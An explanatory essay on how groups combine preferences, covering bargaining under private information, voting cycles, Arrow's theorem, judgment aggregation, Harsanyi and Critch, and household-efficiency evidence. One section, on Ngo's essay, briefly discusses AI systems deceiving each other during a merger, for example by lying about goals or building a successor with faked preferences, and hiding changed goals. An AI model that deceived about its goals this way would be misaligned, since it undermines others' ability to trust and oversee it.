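In the uniform example, the object goes to whoever reports the higher valuation. A version that shares the gains equally has the buyer pay the seller 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2, whether or not he gets the object. If the buyer raises his report slightly above b, he also gets the object from sellers whose valuations are just above b. His payment rises by what those sellers lose on average, so he gains only if the object is worth more than b to him. The buyer therefore does best by reporting honestly, as does the seller, and the pair makes every worthwhile trade. Each person expects to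 gain 1/12 before learning his valuation, for a combined gain of the full 1/6.

The difficulty arises once the buyer and seller know their own valuations. If the buyer's is 0.3 and the seller's is 0.5, the seller keeps the object, but the buyer still owes him 0.17. A buyer with a valuation below about 0.41 expects to lose under this contract, and so does a seller with a valuation above about 0.59. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that people who already know their own valuations might prefer no trade at all.

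The contract therefore has to be binding, as the pizza contract did, and the members must sign it before they learn their own valuations. This suits people founding a firm, who don't yet know which of them will need the company van, better than an existing household, whose members already know a good deal about their own tastes. Everyone who signs must also agree on how likely each valuation is, because the payments depend on those probabilities. If the seller thinks the buyer will probably value the object highly and the buyer disagrees, they will calculate different payments.

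### Adding traders

Private information does little harm in a large market. Gresik and Satterthwaite calculated the loss for the uniform example with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, each wanting to trade one unit. They compared the best possible rule with a price fixed in advance at 1/2. If the numbers of people wanting to buy and sell at that price differ, a lottery decides who trades.

| Traders on each side | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
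|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap needed for the last trade | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gains lost under the best rule | 15.6% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gains lost under a fixed price | 25.0% | 21.9% | 18.3% | 16.1% | 12.6% |

Both rules lead to honest reports, but the fixed price does worse because it makes little use of them. A buyer with a valuation of 0.95 is as likely to lose the lottery as one with a valuation of 0.55.

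The best rule is impractical for a real market because it has to change whenever the likely valuations change, but ordinary markets improve at a similar rate. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) studied a market with m buyers and m sellers in which the price equates reported supply and demand. In any equilibrium, traders misreport by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/m². Doubling the number of traders therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

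Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, explain why buyers have less reason to underbid as a market grows, using an auction in which sellers have no reason to lie. A buyer who bids less than his valuation gains only if his bid would otherwise have set the price, which becomes less likely as more people take part. He also risks losing the object to someone who bid slightly more. In their numerical examples, traders get almost all the possible gains from trade with only six traders on each side.

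These results assume that valuations are independent and that traders are indifferent to risk. They also require additional people who want to trade the same thing. A firm with a hundred interchangeable employees and a hundred similar shifts can set up such a market, but a couple dividing housework can't add more traders.

### Decisions that bind everyone

Adding people has the opposite effect when the group must share one outcome, as John and David share one pizza. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's consent. Each member privately knows how much he would gain or lose from a yes. If valuations are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group agrees on yes when yes is efficient falls to zero as the group grows.

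Suppose the residents of a building are considering a roof garden that would cost 0.4 for each of them. Each resident's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5 and a large building should almost certainly go ahead. The simplest procedure is to ask everyone to pay an equal share:

| Residents | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the garden is worth its cost | 68% | 78% | 86% |
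| Chance that everyone agrees to pay 0.4 | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |

Charging people according to how much they want the garden fails in a large building, because one person's report hardly ever decides whether it gets built. Someone who values the garden at 0.9 can report 0, pay less, and almost certainly get the same result. To keep him honest, the residents can charge him only slightly more than someone who really values it at 0. That person will agree only if he pays nothing, so the residents collect almost no money and can't build the garden. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which every member knows that agreement would be efficient, yet the probability of agreement goes to zero as the group grows.

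A resident of a large building has no reason to admit that he would pay for a roof garden, because his answer has no influence over whether it gets built. In a large market, by contrast, a small buyer's lack of influence over the price removes his reason to lie about his valuation. A group can avoid the problem if it can exclude people who don't pay, for example by locking the roof. It can also drop the requirement that everyone consent, as governments do when they collect taxes, but then some members may end up worse off than if the group had done nothing.

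### Honest procedures instead of a weighted sum

Under the contracts described earlier, a group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which is also the standard result from Harsanyi's theorem. In 2025, the independent AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the members can't themselves build an agent that does this. An all-knowing designer could build one, but members can usually learn one another's utilities only by asking, and anyone may lie.

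The pizza pair shows how this can go wrong. Suppose sausage is off the menu, and the two men choose the topping with the highest total score. If both are honest, pepperoni wins with 5 points to anchovy's 4. David would rather have anchovy, so he says pepperoni is worth 0 to him, and anchovy wins by 4 to 3. If John expects this, he will say anchovy is worth 0 to him. Pepperoni, anchovy and mushroom then tie at 3 points. A random draw could give them mushroom, which both like less than pepperoni.

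Ngo proposes that a group should instead adopt an incentive-compatible procedure. His best-known example is cutting a cake, where one person divides it and the other chooses a piece. Others include giving each member sole charge of one type of decision, choosing a member at random to decide, or voting between two options. Members would bargain over which procedure to use, not over outcomes. Ngo adds that this is more practical, because nobody can list every situation in advance, and a procedure also covers the unforeseen ones.

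When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter can sometimes gain by acting strategically. Suppose Alice likes chocolate and vanilla cake equally, and knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. If the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, she can cut it so that one piece contains slightly more than half the chocolate and no vanilla. Bob takes that piece, and Alice gets nearly three-quarters of the cake. If she instead cut the cake into two pieces she valued equally, she would be guaranteed half, but no more.

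Choosing a member at random gives everyone a reason to be honest, but it can be wasteful. John and David, for example, would both do better with a shared ranking than by tossing a coin each evening to decide whose ranking to follow. Ngo accepts such losses and compares them to the inefficiencies that countries tolerate under democracy in return for trust.

Under the revelation principle, a group with a reliable mediator can achieve through honest reporting anything it could achieve in equilibrium when its members misreport. Requiring honesty therefore doesn't limit what the group can achieve, and any loss comes from the private information. Members can still maximise a weighted sum of their gains in some cases. If they can pay one another, and sign the agreement before they learn their valuations, the expected-externality mechanism maximises the sum of their gains in money.

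One commenter objected that two agents who merge should want a Pareto-efficient result, since otherwise they would choose a better merger, and that this usually means maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied that the commenter had ignored how the two would build the merged agent. In a marriage, the most consistent arrangement might be for one spouse to make every decision while giving full weight to the other's interests. Few people would agree to this, because the spouse in charge would have no reason to keep giving that weight. Each spouse therefore keeps some power, even though their decisions sometimes conflict.

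### Proving what one wants

The Ohio State notes point out that Myerson and Satterthwaite implicitly assume that people can't prove their valuations. If members could prove them, the valuations would no longer be private and the theorem wouldn't apply. Commenters on Ngo's essay suggested two ways in which AI systems, unlike people, might prove their valuations.

The first is joint construction, an idea that one commenter credited to Tim Freeman. Suppose system A wants to prove to system B that it runs a particular program. The two jointly supervise the building of a successor that runs this program, and then A hands its resources to the successor and shuts down. B watched the construction, so it knows what the successor will do.

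Ngo answered that this works only if the program states its goals explicitly, so that the two systems can read and combine them. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B can watch every step of its construction without learning its goals. He also described a way to cheat. A could falsely claim that it gets very angry without cake and so deserves a larger share, then agree to be replaced by a successor that really does get angry. The procedure would then verify the successor's anger, which would strengthen A's bargaining position.

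The commenter replied that the two sides could use training records to identify each system's original goals and base the merger on those, and that a very intelligent system could probably guess another's goals anyway. Ngo doubted this. When both systems are more intelligent, they are better at deceiving each other as well as at detecting deception. Old records may not settle the matter either, because a system whose goals have really changed can look the same as one that has become better at hiding them.

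Another commenter suggested that AI systems might learn to reveal their internal workings in a way that others can verify, on condition that the other side does the same. Systems that could do this would choose to, because they could then reach the best joint outcome instead of using an honest but wasteful procedure. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off a radar alarm, a spy could assure his own side that no attack was under way.

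*Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies a related case, in which facts that are private during bargaining become public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out the agreement. The parties can therefore make the terms depend on those facts, and in some equilibria they always reach an agreement. For example, a supplier who privately expects low costs can sign a contract that sets the price according to audited costs.

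Disclosure therefore solves the problem where it is possible, but Ngo's points about joint construction also apply to it. Inspecting a neural network proves little if nobody can interpret it, and a system that expects an inspection can change its goals beforehand. An auditor can check a supplier's costs against invoices, but has no similar record of John's dislike of anchovy.

Ngo gives examples of human groups that merged more easily because their goals were simple enough to state. A company comes close to having an explicit goal, the value of its shares, which helps companies buy one another. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the fairly simple interests of two ruling families stood in for the many conflicting interests of their subjects.

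## How votes, judgments and beliefs fail to combine

Even if every member's goals were easy to see, nobody lied, and talking took no time or effort, a group would still need a rule for combining its members' opinions. Some of the most natural rules can give the group opinions that no sensible person would hold.

### A majority that goes in circles

John and David changed their pizza only when both agreed. Suppose that a third diner, Erin, joins them and the three decide by majority vote. Cheese and sausage have run out, and they rank the other toppings like this:

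| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| John | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Erin | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

Three diners, David, John and Erin, vote on pairs of toppings. David and John prefer pepperoni to mushroom, David and Erin prefer anchovy to pepperoni, and John and Erin prefer mushroom to anchovy. Each diner ranks the toppings consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

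A swindler can drain money from this group, which he couldn't do to the pair with vetoes. Suppose the three have a mushroom pizza, and he charges 30 cents a swap, which they split equally. If a better topping is worth more than 10 cents to each diner, majorities will vote to swap mushroom for pepperoni, pepperoni for anchovy, and anchovy for mushroom. They then have the pizza they started with and are each 30 cents poorer, and the swindler can start again. Every swap moves two diners up one place in their rankings and the third down two. The third would have blocked it if he had a veto. Without vetoes, this group fails even the standard of weak efficiency.

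All three would gain from a contract to stop swapping, but free bargaining solves the problem only if that contract binds later majorities. Whichever topping they settle on, two of the three prefer another one, and those two will reopen the decision if a majority is allowed to.

The diners could instead drop a topping as soon as it loses a vote. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988) that the order of the votes can then determine the winner, so whoever sets the order can choose the topping. If the diners vote first on mushroom against anchovy, mushroom wins and then loses to pepperoni, John's favourite. Starting with mushroom against pepperoni leads to anchovy, David's favourite, and starting with pepperoni against anchovy leads to mushroom, Erin's favourite.

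Requiring a larger majority makes cycles harder to produce but doesn't rule them out. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a person who compares options on twelve criteria and prefers one option to another if it is better on at least eleven. With twelve or more options, this rule can still produce a cycle, and so can a vote among twelve people that requires a majority of eleven. If all votes count equally, only requiring unanimity prevents every cycle.

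Lotteries helped John and David reach a contract, but *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* shows that lotteries can also create cycles under majority rule. Suppose Erin changes her ranking to mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy. Majorities now prefer pepperoni to both other toppings and mushroom to anchovy, so there is no cycle. Then someone proposes tossing a coin between mushroom and anchovy. If David and Erin each like their own favourite far more than the other two toppings, both prefer the coin toss to pepperoni. John and Erin prefer mushroom to the coin toss, and David and John still prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so majority preferences form a cycle again.

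Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite a 1970 paper by Peter Fishburn, who thought it unreasonable to demand transitivity from groups because majority rule can violate it. That is a fair position for a club that votes once on where to hold its dinner, but a group that faces a long series of offers has more to lose from intransitive preferences.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule for combining rankings would do better. The rule takes each member's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group. Arrow's conditions, in their modern form, are these:

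| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any rankings the members might have | One that works only if members have similar tastes |
| Social ordering | The group's ranking is complete and transitive, though it may include ties | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | Always using a ranking fixed by tradition |
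| Nondictatorship | No member's strict preferences always become the group's | Letting David decide |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how members rank x and y | Awarding points for each place in a ranking |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. The points system, which Jean-Charles de Borda studied in 1781, comes close to meeting them. Suppose a topping gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. With the rankings in the first table, each topping gets 3 points. If Erin moves pepperoni above anchovy, pepperoni has 4 points, mushroom 3 and anchovy 2. Mushroom is now ahead of anchovy, although nobody has changed how they rank those two against each other.

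The central step in a proof of the theorem also uses the original three rankings. Suppose that whenever David and John agree, they get their way against Erin, so the group ranks pepperoni above mushroom. If it also ranks anchovy at least as high as pepperoni, then it ranks anchovy above mushroom, which only David wants. Otherwise it ranks pepperoni above anchovy, which only John wants. Either way, one man gets his way against both others. By independence, he will do so whenever the members divide in the same way over that pair of toppings, and further steps extend his power to every pair. Weak Pareto gives all three diners this power when they agree, and repeating the reasoning shows that smaller groups have it too, until one person has it alone.

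James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow required groups to have a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later defended the ordering condition on different grounds, arguing that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to reach it. In the votes on toppings, the group had no ordering of the options, so the agenda decided the outcome.

Allan Gibbard relaxed the ordering condition by requiring the group's strict preferences, but not its ties, to be transitive. He showed that every rule that meets this weaker condition and Arrow's other requirements creates what he called a liberum veto oligarchy. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, but any oligarch who strictly prefers the second option can veto that ranking. John and David form such an oligarchy if the pairs they leave unranked count as ties.

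Arrow's theorem does not rule out a particular group acting as one agent. It applies to rules that must handle any rankings the members might have, whereas members who know their own tastes can bargain over a single ranking. Arrow also excluded information about how strongly people feel, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

### Consistent judges and an inconsistent court

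Groups need to agree on facts and reasons as well as on what they want. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges hold these opinions:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
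| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for liability and still rejects liability. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

Opinions like these can also cost a group money. Suppose three partners in a fund that bets on lawsuits hold the judges' opinions, and each would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if something he believes is true. By majority vote, the fund buys one ticket on a valid contract, one on a breach, and one on the defendant not being liable. The tickets cost $2.10, but at most two of them can pay out, so the fund is certain to lose at least 10 cents.

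Nehring et al. (2014) compare majority cycles with inconsistent majority judgments. A preference can be stated as a judgment, such as "pepperoni is better than mushroom". A majority of the three diners accepts each of three such judgments, but the three can't all be true.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (accepting either a proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (including whatever follows logically from them), and they require the group's judgments to be the same. The rule for combining judgments must work for any combination of such individual judgments, ignore who holds each opinion, and treat every proposition alike, deciding each one only by what members think of it. No rule can meet all these requirements if the propositions include two independent claims, their conjunction,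 and the negation of that conjunction.

The judges' case proves the result for a group of three. Exactly two judges accept each of the propositions "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable". A rule that ignores who the judges are and what the propositions are about has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent, because a defendant who breached a valid contract is liable. Rejecting them is also inconsistent, because it means finding the defendant liable without a valid contract or a breach.

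One remedy is to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. List and Pettit also describe a more extreme case, in which three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works, and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts that the device works, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third thinks the loss of pay would be too great. Each premise gets two of the three votes, so the company gives up the pay rise even though every worker opposes doing so.

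This remedy makes the group's reasoning consistent, but it can stop the group from acting efficiently. If the workers' votes reflect what they want, all three would gain from agreeing to ignore the procedure and keep the money. Free bargaining would therefore undo the remedy when the procedure overrules everyone. Members may also disagree about which questions should count as premises.

A group can also leave some questions unanswered. If it endorses only what every member accepts, its judgments will be consistent, but List and Pettit warn that it may end up in "suspended animation", unable to get anything done. When there are few questions, a smaller majority is enough for consistency. The court has three questions, so its findings will be consistent if each requires the support of more than two-thirds of the judges. Fewer than a third then reject any given finding, so at least one judge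 accepts all of them, and that judge's opinions are consistent. But the court in the example has only three judges, so more than two-thirds means all of them, and it would decide nothing.

Majority voting sometimes gives consistent results because of how the judges' opinions line up. Suppose an odd number of judges can stand in a row so that, for every question, those who answer yes are all at one end. The majority then agrees with the middle judge on every question, so the court is as consistent as that judge.

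### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955, John Harsanyi showed how a group could use the strength of its members' preferences, information that Arrow had excluded. Choices between lotteries reveal this strength. For example, David scores anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1. If he maximises expected utility, these scores mean he is indifferent between getting pepperoni for certain and tossing a coin between the other two.

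Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility. The group does so too, using the same probabilities as its members. And if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, at least one weight is positive, and the others can be chosen so that none is negative.

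The last premise means that the group's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides which of any two lotteries to hold, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is the group's. With a biased coin, each is an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, behaves this way.

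Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights on members' utilities, so members still have to bargain over them. It also assumes that the group ranks lotteries as a single agent would, which is what the argument for free contracting is supposed to establish. The theorem therefore describes a group agent that already exists, but does not explain how its members would form one.

### Two people who both want the cake

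Ngo, who proposed that groups adopt honest procedures instead of maximising a weighted sum, also argued that such a sum is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values every extra slice as much as the one before. The group then gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent to how the cake is divided, and the smallest inducement could persuade it to give everything to one of them.

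Two people might prefer tossing a coin for a cake to giving it outright to either of them, but an agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Such an agent can't value the fairness of the toss if it cares only about a weighted sum of the two people's cake. Ngo cites Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the axiom behind this restriction because he thinks rational agents should be able to commit to values such as fairness by prior agreement.

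A commenter replied that people who value every slice equally have no reason to mind this arrangement, provided they agree to it early enough. Suppose delivery charges mean that a joint budget will buy 10 cakes for one person or 8 for the other, and each person is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If they split the budget evenly, each gets 5 cakes half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 4.5. If the whole budget goes to whoever is cheaper to supply, each gets 10 cakes half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 5. The group with equal weights gives the whole budget to the cheaper person, and both people prefer this in advance.

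If extra cake matters less to someone who already has plenty, a group that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities will usually divide the cake. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get. With equal weights, Alice and Bob split 10 cakes evenly, and if Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets 8 and he gets 2. A small change in the weights changes the division only slightly, so the group doesn't suddenly switch from giving Bob everything to giving Alice everything.

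Ngo accepted these points but thought the arrangement would fail under slightly less ideal conditions. Whoever learns that he will get no cake has good reason to back out. A friend of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which might divert Bob's share of the budget to her. The reply answers the objection that a weighted sum is too rigid, as long as the agreement is binding and covers such offers. Ngo's remaining worries are about enforcement and foresight, which are problems for any contract, whatever formula its members choose.

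### When members also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch (2017) drops this assumption in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, using the example of a robot that divides a cake between its two owners, Alice and Bob. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot's sensor and a 10 per cent chance of looking green. Bob thinks the reverse, and each knows what the other believes.

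If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27, so both prefer this bet on the colour. But a robot with one belief about the colour and equal weights on its owners would split the cake, because a total of 40 is more than a total of 30 whichever colour it expects. It would do the same for any pair of weights in which neither is more than twice the other. With more unequal weights, it would give the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

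To make the bet, the robot must use each owner's beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that owner. If the owners start with equal weights, the robot gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 after seeing red, and the reverse after seeing green. The relative weight it gives the two people therefore depends on the colour. An ordinary agent that cares about how cake is divided has a belief about the colour and, separately, a utility for each division, so learning the colour doesn't change how it compares the divisions.

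In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind for groups that combine their members' probabilities and utilities separately, then maximise expected utility. If the method must handle any mixture of beliefs and tastes, it will sometimes go against a unanimous preference unless one member is a dictator. Philippe Mongin found in 1995 that the problem doesn't depend on combining beliefs and values separately. If members' beliefs and tastes differ enough, a group with a single belief and a single utility function can respect all their unanimous preferences only by copying one member, and it can't meet a stricter version of the unanimity requirement at all.

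One could reply that a group needn't respect every unanimous preference. Alice and Bob both want the bet, but only because they disagree about the colour, and at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. If red and green were equally likely, the bet would give each of them 15 on average, while splitting the cake would give each of them 20. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that unanimity should bind a group only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that a group that follows this rule can use a weighted average of its members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities.

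The proposal makes sense for a government deciding what is good for its citizens. It is less useful for predicting what people will agree to, because Alice and Bob will sign the bet if nobody stops them. If their robot refused to make the bet, both would prefer one that would make it.

### Weight that follows good predictions

Critch generalises the cake example to any sequence of observations and decisions. An efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated from that owner's own beliefs. After each observation, the plan multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to the observation, so weight shifts towards the owners who predict better. If the owners share beliefs, the ratio between their weights never changes, and Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

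Small disagreements about probabilities can add up to a large shift in weights. Suppose the robot sees a colour every day, independently of the days before. Alice is sure that the chance of red each day is 60 per cent, and Bob is sure that it is 40 per cent. They start with equal weights. If 6 of the first 10 days are red, Alice's weight is 2.25 times Bob's. If 60 of the first 100 are red, her weight is more than 3,000 times his, and the robot has almost stopped serving him.

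Bob accepted this plan because he expected the weights to move in his favour. Once they move against him, he will want to cancel it, so the plan needs a binding agreement even though nobody lied and both knew the terms. A group can therefore be fully efficient when judged by its members' original beliefs while its priorities keep changing.

Critch points out that one can still describe the robot as a single agent with unusual beliefs. It acts as if an unseen coin toss had settled both how the world works and whose utility it should serve. Either Alice is right about the colours and the robot should serve her wishes, or Bob is right and it should serve his. Each observation is then evidence about both facts and values. Critch says that combining an "is" and an "ought" in this way is often considered an error. The description fits the robot's choices, but neither owner believes that good predictions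 make a person's wishes more important.

The result assumes that the owners have already heard one another's views and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should learn from him before betting against him, and might give up some control in exchange for what he knows. The result also doesn't determine how much weight each owner starts with. A robot that serves only Alice is also Pareto-efficient, but Bob would never agree to build it.

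### One goal and no time to talk

In a 1972 book, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the theory of teams, in which all members want the same thing. But each member knows something different and must act before they can share it. They can agree in advance on a rule for how each will act on what he or she learns.

Suppose Ann and Ben run a food stall and share the profits equally. Each morning, Ann packs the drinks and Ben packs the food, and each must pack for either the beach or the town before they can talk. Ann can see whether it is sunny, and Ben can see whether there is a market in town. Sun and a market each have a 50% chance, independently of each other. On a sunny day with no market, a stall at the beach earns $100 and a stall in town earns nothing. On a cloudy market day, the reverse is true. On any other day, either place earns $40. If they pack for different places, they earn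 nothing.

| Rule | Average earnings | Days they pack for different places |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes by the weather, Ben by the market | $50 | 50% |
| Both always pack for the beach | $45 | 0% |
| Ann goes by the weather, Ben always packs for the beach | $35 | 50% |
| Ann phones Ben before he packs | $70 | 0% |

Without the phone, no rule earns more than the first, even one that uses coin tosses. Yet on every sunny market day, Ann packs for the beach and Ben packs for the town. An observer who saw only their choices might think they had different aims. Always packing for the beach would prevent these mismatches, but it would waste the days when the weather and the market both favor the town.

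A team whose members share the same aims may still not find its best rule. If Ann and Ben both always pack for the beach, neither can raise their average earnings by changing rules alone. If only Ann started following the weather, or only Ben started following the market, the average would fall from $45 to $35. It would rise to $50 only if they made both changes together.

Ann and Ben have nothing to bargain over and no reason to mislead each other, since every dollar helps them equally. Their problem is that Ben doesn't learn in time which place Ann is packing for. A call from Ann would let him pack for the same place, raising their average earnings by $20. If a call costs more than that, they do better to skip it and pack for different places half the time.

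## Evidence from households and firms

Economists who study households and firms can see what a group did but seldom what its members wanted. Some check whether a group's purchases are consistent with one another, which requires no knowledge of anyone's tastes. Others look for losses that every member would want to avoid, and a few have run experiments that change what members know or how they are paid.

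### Two weeks of shopping

Now suppose Alice drinks only coffee and Bob drinks only tea. Alice sells coffee and Bob sells tea, so whoever sells the more expensive drink in a given week earns more and gets more say over the $12 the two of them spend on drinks.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a packet of coffee | $1 | $2 |
| Price of a packet of tea | $2 | $1 |
| Packets of coffee bought | 2 | 5 |
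| Packets of tea bought | 5 | 2 |
| Cost of the basket they bought | $12 | $12 |
| Cost of the other week's basket | $9 | $9 |

In week 1, the household could have bought the second basket and kept $3, so its choice revealed a preference for the first. In week 2, it revealed the opposite preference, again with $3 to spare. One person with fixed tastes who wanted more of both drinks wouldn't do this. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases could have come from a single maximiser who always wants more if and only if it contains no cycle of this kind, of any length.

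A pass-or-fail test does not distinguish an inconsistency of a few cents from a large one, so Afriat also devised an efficiency index. Under this index, a purchase counts as preferred only to baskets that would have cost less than a certain fraction of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest fraction at which no contradictions remain. It is 1 for a consistent buyer and 0.75 for this household, because each basket would have cost $9 in the week when the household rejected it, which is 75 per cent of the $12 it spent.

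The household could have saved the missing quarter of its spending. If it had bought each basket in the other week, it would have paid $18 instead of $24 for the same seven packets of coffee and seven of tea. When two purchases contradict each other by different amounts, the index is the higher of the two fractions, because setting aside one comparison is enough to remove the contradiction.

A high score can mean very little, because if prices stay the same and only the budget grows, even random purchases can't contradict each other and would score 1. Researchers therefore compare a household's score with the score random purchases would get under the same budgets. A low score can have several causes, including changes in taste between purchases and errors in the survey data.

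### How an efficient couple can fail the test

Alice and Bob waste none of the $12 they spend each week, since buying more coffee for Alice would mean buying less tea for Bob. They fail Afriat's test because the household gives more weight to Bob's wishes in the first week and to Alice's in the second.

Alice and Bob do lose something over the two weeks. If they had promised to split the $12 evenly every week, Alice would have had six packets of coffee in the first week and three in the second, for a total of nine instead of seven, and Bob would have had two more packets of tea. A household whose members' weights change with prices and incomes can be efficient each week and still miss a gain that a binding side contract would have secured.

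Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out how to recognise an efficient household from its spending. Like the groups with contracts, such a household chooses as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weight μ on Alice's and 1 − μ on Bob's.

If μ is constant, the household has a single utility function, and its purchases must satisfy a condition called symmetry. Suppose the price of good j rises slightly, and the household is compensated with just enough extra money to afford its old basket. Let Sᵢⱼ be the resulting change in its purchases of good i for each dollar of the price rise. Symmetry means that Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ. For example, a compensated rise in the price of bread changes purchases of wine by as much as an equal compensated rise in the price of wine changes purchases of bread.

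If μ moves with prices and income, the household's response has a second part:

Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ.

Here Σᵢⱼ is the response at a fixed weight, which is symmetric. vⱼ is how much a compensated rise in the price of good j shifts the weight towards Alice, and uᵢ is how much more of good i the household buys when the weight shifts that way. The table of uᵢvⱼ terms is usually not symmetric, but because every price affects the balance between the spouses through the single number μ, it has rank one at most, meaning each of its rows is a multiple of the same row. Testing this weaker condition on a couple requires at least five goods, because with fewer any set of responses would satisfy it.

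Browning and Chiappori tested both conditions on Canadian surveys of household spending. They could not reject symmetry for people living alone but rejected it for couples. The couples did satisfy the weaker condition. Their spending also depended on which spouse earned the income, which wouldn't matter to a single maximiser with the same total income.

The comparison with single people is the most persuasive part of the study. If symmetry had failed because of poor data or an unsuitable formula for demand, it would probably have failed for single people too. The comparison isn't perfect, since couples also share goods such as heating, and failing to reject efficiency doesn't prove it. But similar tests on spending in France, Mexico, Taiwan and elsewhere have mostly had the same result. In 2007, Maurizio Mazzocco studied American spending over time and rejected the hypothesis that spouses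 can commit to future divisions of resources, as Alice and Bob would have to.

These tests examine only how a household divides what it spends, so a family that lost part of its income by dividing work badly could still pass if it spent the rest efficiently.

### Manure and labour in Burkina Faso

In parts of West Africa, husbands and wives in farming families manage separate plots, so researchers can look for such losses directly. If two plots are alike and carry the same crop, an efficient household puts the same amount of work and manure into each. If one plot gets more work, the last hour spent there adds less food than it would on the other plot, so moving that hour would increase the total harvest. Every member could then have more food, whatever they want to do with it.

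Udry (1995), in *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, used a survey of 150 households in six villages in Burkina Faso. Interviewers visited each household about every ten days over three seasons, from 1981 to 1983, and recorded what went into each of 4,655 plots and what came out. On average, women's plots yielded more per hectare than men's, but they were much smaller, and women tended to grow different crops. Udry therefore compared plots within the same household that had the same crop in the same year, and he adjusted for size, slope, soil and location. Women's plots then yielded much less:

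| Crop | Average yield (thousand CFA francs per hectare) | Shortfall on women's plots | Shortfall as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crops | Just under 90 | 27.7 | Over 30% |
| Millet | 31 | 10.4 | 33% |
| White sorghum | 41 | 19.4 | 47% |
| Vegetable crops, such as groundnuts and okra | 134 | 34.3 | 26% |

Women's plots received much less labour from the household's men and children than men's plots did, and almost all the manure went to plots that men controlled. Udry found no sign that men and women got different results from the same inputs.

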